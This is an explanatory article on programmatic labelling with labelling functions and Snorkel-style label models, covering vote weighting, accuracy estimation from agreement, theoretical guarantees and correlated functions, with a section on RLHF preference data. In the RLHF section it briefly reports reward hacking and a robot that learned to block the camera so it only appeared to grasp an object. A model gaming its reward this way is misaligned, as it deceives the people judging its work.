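# Programmatic labelling with labelling functions: how it works, how good the labels are, and why RLHF still needs people

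## What are labelling functions, and what were they meant to replace?

In programmatic labelling, people write short programs, called labelling functions, that label machine learning training data in bulk, instead of labelling each example by hand. Each program is crude and gets some examples wrong, so a statistical model estimates how accurate each one is and combines their outputs into a single set of training labels. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the approach in 2016 under the name "data programming" and described a system built around it, Snorkel, the following year. It is a form of weak supervision, which means training a model on cheap, noisy labels instead of hand-checked ones.

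### The cost of hand labels

Supervised learning is the standard way to train a classifier. Developers collect examples with labels attached (this comment is spam, this scan shows a tumour), and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. If there are enough examples and they are representative, the model also does well on new cases.

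Much of the work of building a model used to be deciding by hand which properties of a text or an image it should take into account. Deep neural networks learn those properties from raw data, which mostly eliminated that job and left the labels as the bottleneck. According to *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), such networks need tens of thousands to millions of labelled examples to reach peak performance.

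A hand label, which a person gives after looking at the example, is cheap when most people can do the work, as with spotting spam, and expensive when it takes an expert, as with reading a mammogram. According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, hand-labelled training sets often take person-months or years to assemble, clean and debug, especially when the labellers must be experts. Even then, the sets can be small. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, wanted to train a program to extract facts such as "this person works for that company" from text. The standard hand-labelled collections for the task contained 16,771 examples from a little over 1,000 documents.

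The other problem with hand labels is easier to overlook. They record somebody's answer but not the reason for it, so they may be useless when the question changes. If a company has sorted its customer reviews into positive and negative and then decides that it needs a "neutral" class, somebody has to read the reviews again. If the labels come from code, the team edits the code and runs it again. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, named shifting specifications as one of the conditions that their method was meant for.

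### What a labelling function does

A labelling function is a program that takes an example and either returns a label or abstains. In symbols, it is a map λ: X → Y ∪ {abstain}, where X is the set of possible examples and Y is the set of labels. The option to abstain makes these programs easy to write, because the author needs a rule for only some of the cases.

The Snorkel paper has a typical one. The task is to find sentences in medical papers which report that a chemical brings on a disease. Another program has already tagged the names of chemicals and diseases, and `pair` is one chemical–disease pair in one sentence. Simplified, the function comes down to this:

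```python
def causes(pair):
    if "causes" not in pair.words_between:
        return None
    return pair.chemical_comes_first
```

If the word "causes" does not appear between the two names, the function abstains (`None`). If it does, the function votes True when the chemical comes first and False when the disease comes first, because the disease is then described as the cause. The rule misses other phrasings, such as "induces" and "leads to", but other functions can cover them.

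A labelling function's coverage is the share of examples on which it votes rather than abstains, and its accuracy is the share of those votes that are right. *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020) defines accuracy as α = P(λ(x) = y | λ(x) ≠ abstain), where y is the true label. A function that votes on one example in a hundred and is always right therefore has a coverage of 1% and an accuracy of 100%.

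Raising a labelling function's coverage tends to lower its accuracy. Snorkel's introductory tutorial shows this with YouTube comments, where spammers often ask people to "check out" their channel. A function that votes "spam" whenever a comment contains "check out" covers 21.4% of the comments. Shortening the search to "check" raises coverage to 25.8%, but some of the added votes are wrong because they catch fans who write that they check back often to push up the view count. A looser pattern, "check" followed somewhere later by "out", covers 23.4% and picks up "check it out" without most of those mistakes. Accuracy here is judged by eye, because the training comments have no labels to compute it from.

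For their mathematical analysis in 2016, Ratner and colleagues assumed that labelling functions had accuracies between 80% and 90% and coverages between 30% and 50%, which they considered roughly in line with what their users wrote. The coverage range looks high, since only one of the first five functions in the spam tutorial (a toy problem) falls within it. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) describes the usual functions as inexpensive and "often highly unreliable".

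### Three functions for genes and diseases

The example that introduced the idea in 2016 shows how functions of different kinds overlap. The task is to decide whether a sentence that mentions a gene and a disease states that the gene causes the disease (+1) or not (−1). A user writes three functions:

| Function | Condition | Vote if the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | The gene and disease appear together in a database of known relations | +1 |
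| λ₂ | The words between the two names include "not cause" | −1 |
| λ₃ | The words between them include "associated", and the pair appears in a second database | +1 |

Each abstains when its condition isn't met. Ratner and colleagues expected λ₁ to label few examples with relatively high accuracy, and λ₂ to label many more with lower accuracy. The third combines the other two approaches.

Suppose a sentence reads "gene A does not cause disease B", and the first database lists that pair. λ₁ votes +1 because it checks only the pair, not what the sentence says about it. λ₂ correctly votes −1, so merging the votes can correct λ₁'s error. A worse case is the sentence "gene A is not associated with disease B" when both databases list the pair. λ₂ abstains because the word "cause" doesn't occur, and λ₁ and λ₃ both wrongly vote +1. Merging the votes can't correct this error because no function votes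 −1.

Almost anything that emits a label can serve as a labelling function. Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, group the common sources roughly as follows:

- Patterns and rules of thumb, such as keywords in a text or the presence of a certain object in an image.
- Knowledge bases. To find married couples in news articles, for instance, a function can look the names up in DBpedia, a public database of facts.
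- Other classifiers and off-the-shelf tools, usually built for a different task. Google used an existing topic model to rule out content that had nothing to do with the products it wanted to find.
- Crowd workers. Each worker counts as one function, which abstains on every item that the worker did not see.

The last entry means that hand labels can also be used, as one more noisy source. The people who write the rules are usually experts in the subject. They read a small sample of the data (the development set), draft a function, look at what it labels and revise it. Zhang and colleagues note that this can be slow and difficult even for experts. Programmatic labelling therefore moves expert labour from labelling examples to writing rules, in the hope that one rule can replace thousands of hand labels.

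### From votes to a trained model

Writing the functions is the first of three stages. The system then runs every function on every unlabelled example and stores the results in a label matrix, with a row for each example and a column for each function. Most cells in a typical matrix are abstentions.

The second stage combines each row of votes into one label. Counting votes leaves a tie whenever one good function and one bad function disagree, so the system uses a statistical model called a label model. It estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree and disagree with one another, without needing the correct labels, and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. It outputs a probabilistic label, such as "80% positive".

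In the third stage the developers train an ordinary classifier, the end model, on the probabilistic labels. The end model can label examples on which all the functions abstain, because it uses the whole text and can pick up other words that tend to occur alongside the ones in the rules. In an example from Ratner and colleagues' Snorkel paper, all 33 functions abstained on a sentence about a patient whose myasthenia gravis (a disease that weakens the muscles) showed itself after a dose of magnesium. A neural network trained on the merged labels correctly marked the sentence as a case of a chemical causing a disease.

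Teams that use labelling functions still need some hand labels. Snorkel's designers assumed that users would have a small labelled development set and a separate labelled test set to check whether the end model works. The functions replace the hand-labelled training set, which can be orders of magnitude larger. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many hand labels a team could have bought instead. The number at which ordinary supervised training starts to outperform weak supervision is called the crossover point, and it varies by task.

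### Where the idea came from

Both halves of the method are older than 2016. The statistical half comes from medicine, where the people who compile a patient's record make mistakes and often no one knows the true answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate anyway. Researchers later applied the same reasoning to crowdsourcing, where many strangers label data for small payments and some are careless.

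Distant supervision is an earlier form of programmatic labelling. Mintz and colleagues applied it to text on a large scale in 2009, following related work in bioinformatics from a decade earlier. They took Freebase, a database of facts, and assumed that any Wikipedia sentence that named two things connected in Freebase might express that connection. This gave them 1.8 million known facts to train from, about a hundred times as many as the hand-labelled collections offered. Often, though, the sentence doesn't express the connection. Freebase lists Nantes as located in France, but a sentence about how Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France names both places and doesn't indicate where Nantes is. Even so, 67.6% of the 10,000 facts the trained system extracted were correct.

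Ratner and colleagues combined the two in 2016. A distant-supervision rule became one labelling function among several (λ₁ above is an example), and programs replaced the fallible observers of 1979. They acknowledged that their simplest model is equivalent to the basic crowdsourcing model. But crowdsourcing theory mostly deals with a large number of workers who each label a few items, while data programming has a handful of functions that each label a large part of the data. Users could also declare how their functions depend on one another, for example that one usually corrects another's mistakes.

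Snorkel turned this into software. Its designers first planned to have users specify the types and correlations of their functions, but found in weekly office hours that people needed something much simpler. A labelling function therefore became any snippet of Python that returns a label or abstains. Stanford DAWN's *Snorkel and The Dawn of Weakly Supervised Machine Learning* lists several early applications, including medical records at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and, with the Food and Drug Administration, reports of adverse drug reactions.

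### The labels that RLHF needs

The tasks so far all have a category as their answer, but language models created a demand for another kind of label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn models that merely continue a text into assistants that answer questions, starts from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, producing a preference pair. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be wrong, since the label records only that one is better than the other.

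Developers then train a reward model on many such pairs, so that it gives preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones. In the last step, policy optimisation, the language model being trained (the policy) writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

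where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term penalises the policy π for drifting away from the model it started as, π_ref, and β sets how heavily. It is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy can find answers that score well without being good. This is reward hacking. In InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, the reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts and the final step used 31,000, by Lambert's account. Recipes since then have many more stages and far more data, and in some of them a verifiable reward, computed by a program that checks the result against a unit test or an answer key, does part of the work.

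OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compared human judgment with a hand-written definition of what counts as good, before the method reached language models. The researchers wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. They spent two hours writing a reward function, a short formula over the robot's height, rotation and speed, and the robot learned to flip. Then they had a person watch pairs of video clips and pick the better one, about 900 times, which took under an hour. Training on those choices produced a more elegant backflip. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a task can be easy to judge and hard to specify. Human judgment was also fallible. In the same project, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to have grasped it.

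Preference pairs have both of the problems that labelling functions were invented to solve. They are expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller purchase is a contract of about $500,000. They also become outdated, because comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, and that model keeps changing. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data for this reason and use AI feedback, where a language model gives the preference labels or scores instead of a person.

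Some pairs need no judge of either kind. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a script can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. If the prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a few lines of code can check which of two poems follows that rule, but not which poem is better. So which of the labels that RLHF needs can a program supply?

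## How are conflicting votes turned into labels without an answer key?

The label model tries to produce good labels from the conflicting votes of crude labelling functions. It has to work out which functions to trust without seeing any correct labels. Three functions are enough for this if they make their mistakes independently, and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

### Counting the votes

Each row of the label matrix holds the votes on one example. In a two-class task, each cell is +1 (plus), −1 (minus) or 0 (abstain). Suppose there are three functions, none of them ever abstains, and the two classes are equally common. The first function is 90% accurate, and the other two are each 60% accurate. On one example, the first votes plus and the other two vote minus.

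Majority vote adds up the row and takes the sign of the total. The total here is −1, so the label is minus. This label is probably wrong, because two poor functions outvoted a good one.

In their own systems before 2016, Ratner and colleagues instead put the functions in a fixed order and took the first label that any of them produced. This gets the example right if the best function comes first. But finding a good order often took an expert weeks or longer, and the label stays the same whether or not the remaining functions agree with it.

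### Weighting the votes

The 2016 label model describes each function i by its coverage βᵢ and its accuracy αᵢ. In the simplest version the functions err independently: given the true label, a mistake by one function makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The probability of a row of votes Λ together with a true label Y is then a product with one factor per function:

μ(Λ, Y) = ½ · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

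Here pᵢ is βᵢαᵢ if function i votes correctly, βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) if it votes incorrectly, and 1 − βᵢ if it abstains. The ½ is there because the classes are equally common.

In the example, every β is 1. If the true label is plus, the first function is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the true label is minus, only the first is wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Plus is four times as likely as minus, so the probabilistic label is 80% plus.

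It is quicker to work with odds. A vote from a function with accuracy α multiplies the odds of its label by α/(1 − α), which is 9 for the first function and 1.5 for each of the others. One vote for plus and two against give 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the label model amounts to a weighted vote in which a function's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. In the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues write this as

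wᵢ = ½ log(αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)) and P(Y = +1 | Λ) = σ(2 · Σ wᵢΛᵢ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The three weights are about 1.10, 0.20 and 0.20. The weighted sum is 0.69, and σ(1.39) is 0.8, as before.

A function that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the opposite label. This weighting rule is classical. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing that log-odds weights are optimal for voters who err independently.

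Over a whole dataset, the three functions split in the following ways.

| Votes | Share of examples | Label model's confidence in the first function's label | Chance that majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34% | 95% | 95% |
| The second or third stands alone | 48% | 90% | 90% |
| The first stands alone | 18% | 80% | 20% |

Majority vote is right on 79% of the examples, and the weighted vote on 90%. The weighted vote always matches the first function's vote, because the other two together can't outweigh it, so it is exactly as accurate as the first function. The two weak functions affect only the confidence in each label, which ranges from 80% when both disagree with the first function to 95% when both agree with it.

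An abstention doesn't change the odds, because the factor 1 − βᵢ is the same for both labels and cancels out. This simplification leaves out some evidence. For example, if a function votes "spam" when it finds the phrase "check out" and abstains otherwise, a comment on which it abstains is slightly less likely to be spam.

### Estimating the accuracies from agreement

The calculation so far relied on knowing that the accuracies were 90%, 60% and 60%. In practice nobody knows them, so Ratner and colleagues looked for the values of α and β that make the observed label matrix most probable. The true label of each example x is unknown, so they sum over both possibilities and maximise

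Σₓ log[ μ(λ(x), +1) + μ(λ(x), −1) ],

where λ(x) is the row of votes on x. For plus, minus, minus, the term in brackets is ½ × 0.144 + ½ × 0.036 = 0.09, so a model with the right accuracies expects 9% of the rows to look like this. Fitting the model means finding accuracies for which the expected frequency of each row matches the observed one.

The evidence about each function's accuracy is how often the other two outvote it. The first function is outvoted on 18% of the examples, and the second and third on 24% each. If all three were equally accurate, these shares would be equal.

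Ratner and colleagues fitted the model by stochastic gradient descent, which improves the estimates in many small steps. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method alternates between estimating the labels from the current accuracies and estimating the accuracies from the current labels. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) solves for the accuracies directly, without repeated steps, taking three labelling functions at a time.

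We can rescale each accuracy α to a = 2α − 1, which is 1 for a perfect function, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a function that is always wrong. The three functions have a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0.2 and a₃ = 0.2. If a function always votes, a is also the average of λY, the vote times the true label, because the product is +1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong.

Now multiply two functions' votes. Since Y is either +1 or −1, Y² = 1, and so λ₁λ₂ = (λ₁Y)(λ₂Y). If the functions err independently, the average of a product is the product of the averages:

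E[λ₁λ₂] = E[λ₁Y] · E[λ₂Y] = a₁a₂

The true label appears in the middle of this equation and at neither end. The left side needs only the two columns of votes. It is +1 when the functions agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is twice the agreement rate minus one. In the example, the first function agrees with each of the others on 58% of the examples, and the second and third agree on 52%. This gives

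- a₁a₂ = 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16
- a₁a₃ = 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16
- a₂a₃ = 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04

There are three equations and three unknowns. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and the first function's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 0.2 for each of the other two functions, so their accuracy is 60%.

Two functions would not be enough to determine their accuracies, because an agreement rate of 58% could come from accuracies of 90% and 60% or from 70% each.

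Even with three functions, the agreement rates fit two sets of accuracies. If every a changed sign, all the products would stay the same, so accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates. Fu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the functions are better than chance on average, which no amount of unlabelled data can establish. If most of the functions were worse than chance, the label model would reverse the labels and assign them high confidence.

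The estimates are also sensitive to noise when the functions are weak. With 1,000 examples, the 52% agreement between the two weak functions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If it came out at 51%, the formula would give the first function an impossible accuracy of 107%. With 100,000 examples, the estimate would typically fall within two points of 90%. Fu and colleagues proved a general bound in which the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples but grows with 1/a⁵, where a is the value for the weakest function. That factor is about 3 if the weakest function is 90% accurate and 3,125 if it is 60% accurate. The bound describes the worst case, but it shows why having a lot of raw data matters so much to a team with poor functions.

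With more than three functions, each one belongs to many triplets, which give slightly different answers. Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of these answers. When they used one random triplet per function instead, performance fell by 23.8 points on average. They also found that functions need to be able to abstain, because replacing abstentions with random votes lowered performance by 25.6 points. On the task of finding married couples in news articles, the direct solution took 0.017 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for the iterative method.

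Rozza and colleagues compared weights inferred from agreement with weights fitted on an answer key, using nine small language models in place of the functions. The models answered 1,560 questions, most of them multiple choice. The researchers estimated each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone, then merged the answers with log-odds weights. This was 5.5 points more accurate than giving every model an equal vote. Weights fitted on the correct answers had no statistically significant advantage over the inferred ones. That is good evidence that agreement can stand in for an answer key, at least for these models and questions. The merged answers were right 76.9% of the time, though, only 2 points better than the best single model. As in the three-function example, much of the benefit of weighting comes from following the most accurate voter.

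### Training on labels that may be wrong

The label model's output goes to the end model as a probability. Rounding 80% to "plus" would throw away the warning that one label in five like it is wrong. Ratner and colleagues avoid this with a noise-aware loss, which averages the usual training loss over the possible labels:

loss(x) = P(Y = +1 | Λ) · ℓ(h(x), +1) + P(Y = −1 | Λ) · ℓ(h(x), −1)

Here h(x) is the end model's prediction and ℓ measures its error against a given label. For the running example, the loss is 0.8 · ℓ(h(x), +1) + 0.2 · ℓ(h(x), −1). With the standard logistic loss, this is lowest when the end model gives plus a probability of 80%. A 95% label favours its class more strongly, and a 50% label favours neither class.

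This matters even when only one function votes on an example. Majority vote gives its label full weight. The label model gives the label 90% probability if the vote came from the first function and 60% if it came from the second, so the end model learns more from the better source.

Some later systems round the label model's output to hard labels. *SALUS* (2026) describes a tool that finds errors in tests of how well AI systems translate plain-language questions into database queries. It turns the outputs of several AI agents into functions that vote on whether the test's own answer is correct, and a label model merges the votes. The tool then keeps only the highest-ranked tasks from each class and gives them hard labels. This also limits the damage from doubtful labels, but it discards the tasks ranked in the middle.

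The end model can also label examples on which every function abstains, such as the magnesium sentence from the Snorkel paper: "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". Other training sentences presumably described a disease that appeared "after" the "administration" of a drug and also contained a phrase that some function recognised. If most of those sentences were labelled plus, the network could learn to associate the surrounding words with plus and apply this to the magnesium sentence.

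Across that task as a whole, the label model on its own found 30.4% of the true chemical–disease links, and the end model found 54.3%. But only 38.8% of the links the end model reported were real, compared with 52.3% for the label model. Researchers usually combine these two measures, called recall and precision, into an F1 score (their harmonic mean, here on a scale of 0 to 100), which was 38.5 for the label model and 45.3 for the end model. On the married-couples task, however, the end model had the lower F1 score, 54.2 compared with 57.4.

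The functions and the end model can use different data. For one medical task, Ratner and colleagues wrote functions that read radiologists' reports and trained a network on the accompanying X-ray images, so the finished classifier needs only the image.

None of this happens automatically, as an example from Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, shows. Their rule labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise abstains. An end model that only weighs individual words can fit these labels perfectly by learning only those two words, but it would then be useless on reviews the rule doesn't cover. The researchers instead trained a simple classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a pretrained network that places texts with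 similar meanings close together. In the worst of five training runs, it mislabelled 16% of the negative uncovered reviews and 29% of the positive ones, whereas guessing would mislabel half.

The classifier also corrected some of the rule's mistakes. Among the covered negative reviews, the rule mislabelled 11% and the classifier at most 4%. The classifier didn't help with the covered positive reviews, where the rule mislabelled 33% and the classifier up to 35%.

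Lang and colleagues explain both effects through an example's neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same review. Suppose an uncovered review has many paraphrases that the rule labels correctly. A classifier that treats paraphrases alike can't get the uncovered review wrong without also getting many of the labelled ones wrong, and training discourages that. Both effects therefore depend largely on the end model's ability to recognise similar examples, which comes mostly from pretraining and not from the labelling functions.

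### The 2016 theorem

Ratner and colleagues also proved a result about how much raw data the method needs. Let m be the number of functions and |S| the number of unlabelled examples, and pick a target error ε. If m is at least 2,000 and

|S| ≥ (356/ε²) · log(m/3ε),

then the expected squared error of the estimated accuracies is at most ε² per function, averaged over the functions. The end model's expected loss is at most χ + ε/(27ρ) above the best that a model of its type could achieve. The end model here is a linear classifier, ρ is the strength of a penalty that keeps its weights small, and χ allows for imperfect training.

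Because of the ε², halving the error takes four times as many examples, ignoring the logarithm. Ordinary supervised learning has the same rate, but there each additional example needs a hand label. Here the additional examples are unlabelled and the number of functions stays the same, so a team could write its functions once and keep improving the classifier by collecting more raw text.

The rate is impressive, but the constants are large. For 2,000 functions, the formula requires about 313,000 examples at ε = 0.1 and about 40 million at ε = 0.01. The guarantee at ε = 0.1 adds almost no information about the accuracies, because the theorem already assumes that they lie between 80% and 90%. It also assumes coverages between 30% and 50%.

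The figure of 2,000 functions comes from the proof's condition that the votes should leave little doubt about the true label. Ratner and colleagues give a formula for other accuracies and coverages in an appendix, but even the most favourable values it allows (accuracies of about 94% and coverages of 50%) would require around 370 functions. The paper's four applications had between 7 and 146. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so smaller sets may work well. They did in the experiments, though the theorem doesn't explain why. With the same functions, the label model beat the old method of taking the first vote in a fixed order by an average of 2.34 F1 points.

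The theorem makes two more assumptions, both about the data. The first is that the votes follow the independent model, with no correlated errors. The second is that once the votes are known, the example's other features carry no further information about its label. Lang and colleagues object that if this were true, training a classifier would gain nothing, because the votes would already contain everything the text could reveal about the label. No function voted on the magnesium sentence, so under the second assumption its words could not help anyone to classify it. The network classified it correctly because the assumption is false. The theorem's guaranteed learning rate therefore depends on an assumption that rules out the end model's most useful ability, which is to classify examples that no function voted on.

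Fu and colleagues later proved a bound that doesn't require the label model to be exactly right. Two of its three terms, the ordinary error from training on a finite sample and the error in the estimated accuracies, shrink as the unlabelled data grows. The third measures how far the label model is from the true relationship between examples and labels, and it stays the same however much data there is. This seems a more realistic account, in which adding unlabelled data helps until the label model's own mistakes account for most of the error.

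In the 2019 version of the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues kept the labelling functions fixed and found that performance improved on all three tasks they tested as they added raw documents. In finding mentions of pain in patients' records, going from 100 to 50,000 documents raised the F1 score by 8.1 points. These results confirm the predicted direction but are a fairly loose test of the predicted rate.

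### When does weighting beat majority vote?

Majority vote needs no model and no estimates, so the label model is worth using only if it labels more accurately. Its possible gain in accuracy depends on the label density, the average number of functions that vote on an example. The Snorkel paper distinguishes three cases.

When the density d (the average number of votes per example) is low, most examples have one vote or none. Weighted and unweighted votes can differ only where functions disagree, which is rare. If every function is better than chance and their average accuracy is ᾱ, the expected gain in label accuracy from weighting is at most d²ᾱ(1 − ᾱ). With one vote for every five examples and an average accuracy of 75%, that is less than one percentage point.

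When each example gets many votes, a simple majority vote already works well because the errors cancel out. If the functions are better than chance on average, the most that weighting the votes can add shrinks exponentially as the number of votes per example grows. For functions that always vote and are 75% accurate on average, weighting adds at most 5 percentage points of accuracy with 24 functions and a quarter of a point with 48.

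The label model helps most in between, when many examples have a few conflicting votes. The three-function example is such a case, with a gain of almost 11 points. Ratner and colleagues measured smaller gains on real tasks. The table shows them next to the end model's gain over training on an unweighted average of the votes.

| Task | Votes per example | Gain in label accuracy (points) | Gain in end model (points) |
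|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 2.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 1.4 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Pain in patients' records | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Chemical reactions | 1.2 | 0.1 | 5.5 |

The end-model gains are in F1, except for the X-ray task, which is scored by how reliably the classifier ranks abnormal images above normal ones. On a sixth task, which used crowd workers as labelling functions, the end model gained 3.1 points of accuracy.

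The gains in label accuracy somewhat overstate the label model's advantage over majority vote. The paper counts a tied majority vote as a failure, so the label model gets credit for breaking a tie correctly and loses nothing for breaking it wrongly. Even a coin toss would earn credit for half of all ties. With so few votes per example, ties must be a large share of the conflicts.

On the chemical reactions task, weighting barely changed which label won, yet the end model improved more than on any other task. The noise-aware loss probably explains this. When only one function votes on an example, weighting can't change the label, but it does change how much the end model relies on that label. Judging a label model only by how often its labels differ from the majority vote would miss this effect.

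Density isn't a reliable guide by itself, since the last two tasks have the same density but very different gains in label accuracy. Snorkel therefore uses the balance of plus and minus votes on each example to calculate how many labels weighting could possibly correct, and falls back on majority vote if the number is small. It used majority vote for the chemical reactions, which made each run 1.8 times as fast. Given the gain in the end model, the extra speed may not have justified skipping the weighting. Under the same test, Snorkel used majority vote on the chemical–disease task until there were nine functions.

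Later comparisons differ on how much weighting matters. Fu and colleagues trained end models on label-model labels and on majority-vote labels for seven tasks. The label model was ahead by 30 to 34 F1 points on three tasks and by 0.5 to 4 points on the other four. In all three tasks with large gains, the class of interest was rare, at 3% to 12% of the examples. But one of the three was finding married couples in the same news articles that Ratner and colleagues used in the Snorkel paper, where the gain was 1.4 points. The two teams used different sets of functions, and Fu and colleagues' majority-vote baseline scored only 19.3, while the unweighted average in the Snorkel paper scored 52.8. Much of a large advantage over majority vote may therefore be due to a weak baseline.

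A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) gives a more modest estimate. It replaced the training labels with votes from simulated annotators and merged them either by majority or by Dawid and Skene's method. For a classifier that reads short sequences of letters, Dawid and Skene's weighting scored 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points higher than majority vote. For a simpler one that reads whole words, the difference stayed below one point, because label noise wasn't what limited its performance.

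Lang and colleagues conclude from earlier benchmark results that most methods of combining rules don't significantly beat majority vote once the end model has been trained. Their own work suggests this may be because a good end model corrects some of the wrong labels itself, leaving less for a better label model to fix.

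## When does the denoising fail?

Snorkel's designers describe the label model as a way to denoise the functions' votes. It can remove only some kinds of noise, because it treats agreement between functions as evidence that they are right. If two functions agree because they contain the same mistake, the label model overestimates the accuracy of both, and more unlabelled data won't correct that.

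### Functions that share a mistake

Take two labelling functions that are copies of each other, and any third function. Fu and colleagues' triplet method computes the first function's rescaled accuracy (1 for a perfect function, 0 for a coin toss) from the average products of votes:

a₁² = E[λ₁λ₂] · E[λ₁λ₃] / E[λ₂λ₃]

The copies always agree, so E[λ₁λ₂] is 1. They also agree with the third function equally often, so the other two terms cancel. The formula gives an accuracy of 100%, however bad the copied function is.

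Ratner and colleagues give an extreme case in the Snorkel paper. Five functions are copies of one another and are 50% accurate, no better than chance. Five others are 99% accurate and err independently. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the good functions are 50% accurate.

This happens because the label model chooses the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable. Consider a row in which the five good functions all agree, as they do on 95% of the examples. With the correct accuracies, they vote this way with probability 0.48 (½ × 0.99⁵). Five independent coin tosses would match the copies' votes with probability 1/32, so the whole row has probability 0.0149. Now suppose that the copies are always right and the good functions are tossing coins. The true label matches the copies with probability ½, and the five coin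 tosses match the good functions' votes with probability 1/32, so the row has probability 0.0156. The wrong accuracies fit every row better than the correct ones, slightly when the good functions agree and by much more when one dissents.

The resulting labels repeat the copies' coin tosses, so they are right half the time but marked as 100% certain. Majority vote would do better, because it is right whenever the copies are right and ties on nearly all the other examples.

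By the same calculation, if the good functions have a more ordinary accuracy of 80% instead of 99%, two copies of a coin toss, rather than five, are enough for the wrong accuracies to fit better than the correct ones.

Bach, He and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on real data in *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*. As they added copies of a random function to the 33 functions for the chemical–disease task, the independent label model's estimate of that function's accuracy rose.

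Labelling functions that nearly copy one another are common. Ratner and colleagues saw users write several variations of one search pattern or draw on overlapping knowledge bases. In an application that Bach and colleagues describe, a collaborator had paired every function that looked at the words in a sentence with another that looked at their dictionary forms. The two forms were often identical, and the duplication significantly degraded performance.

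### Learning which functions are correlated

A label model can allow for near-copies if it has a list of them. Users can rarely supply that list, because the correlations differ between datasets and change whenever someone edits a function. Bach and colleagues estimate the correlations from the votes. Their method takes one function at a time and predicts its votes from the other functions' votes and the unknown true label, summing over both possible labels. A penalty pushes the weight on each pair of functions towards zero. If a pair's weight stays above a threshold, the method treats the two functions as correlated and adds a term for them to the label model.

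*Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (Varma, Sala and colleagues, 2019) uses a matrix that records how every pair of labelling functions varies together. The method splits this matrix into a part that a shared true label would produce and a sparse remainder, which shows the correlated pairs. The table gives F1 scores for both methods.

| Task | Functions | Assuming independence | Bach and colleagues | Varma and colleagues |
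|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease names in papers | 233 | 66.3 | 68.9 | – |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 33 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Polarity of electronic parts | 12 | 88.1 | 88.7 | – |
| Aggressive bone tumours | 17 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Action or romance films | 5 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
| People in photographs | 3 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 63.9 |

The gains are modest but consistent. On the photographs, the older method found no correlations, and the newer one gained 4.4 points by finding one correlated pair. On the tumours, the newer method found a group of functions that all relied on how sharp the tumour's edge was.

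Ratner and colleagues also tested structure learning on 125 functions that participants in a user study had written to find married couples in the news. They pooled the functions, expecting a lot of redundancy. With learned correlations, the pooled functions reached an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's set. Some of that gain presumably came from having more functions, not from modelling their correlations. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully. On the chemical–disease task, Snorkel's automatically chosen threshold added 0.7 points, but lower thresholds made the model overfit.

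Modelling correlations can also do harm, even when the correlations are real. *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) used 135 functions that look for words or word pairs in film reviews, and 85 that distinguish professors' biographies from teachers'. Many of these functions obviously depend on each other; for example, "not worth" should overrule "worth". The researchers used the true labels to rank the dependencies by how strongly the data supported them, then added them to the label model, starting with the strongest.

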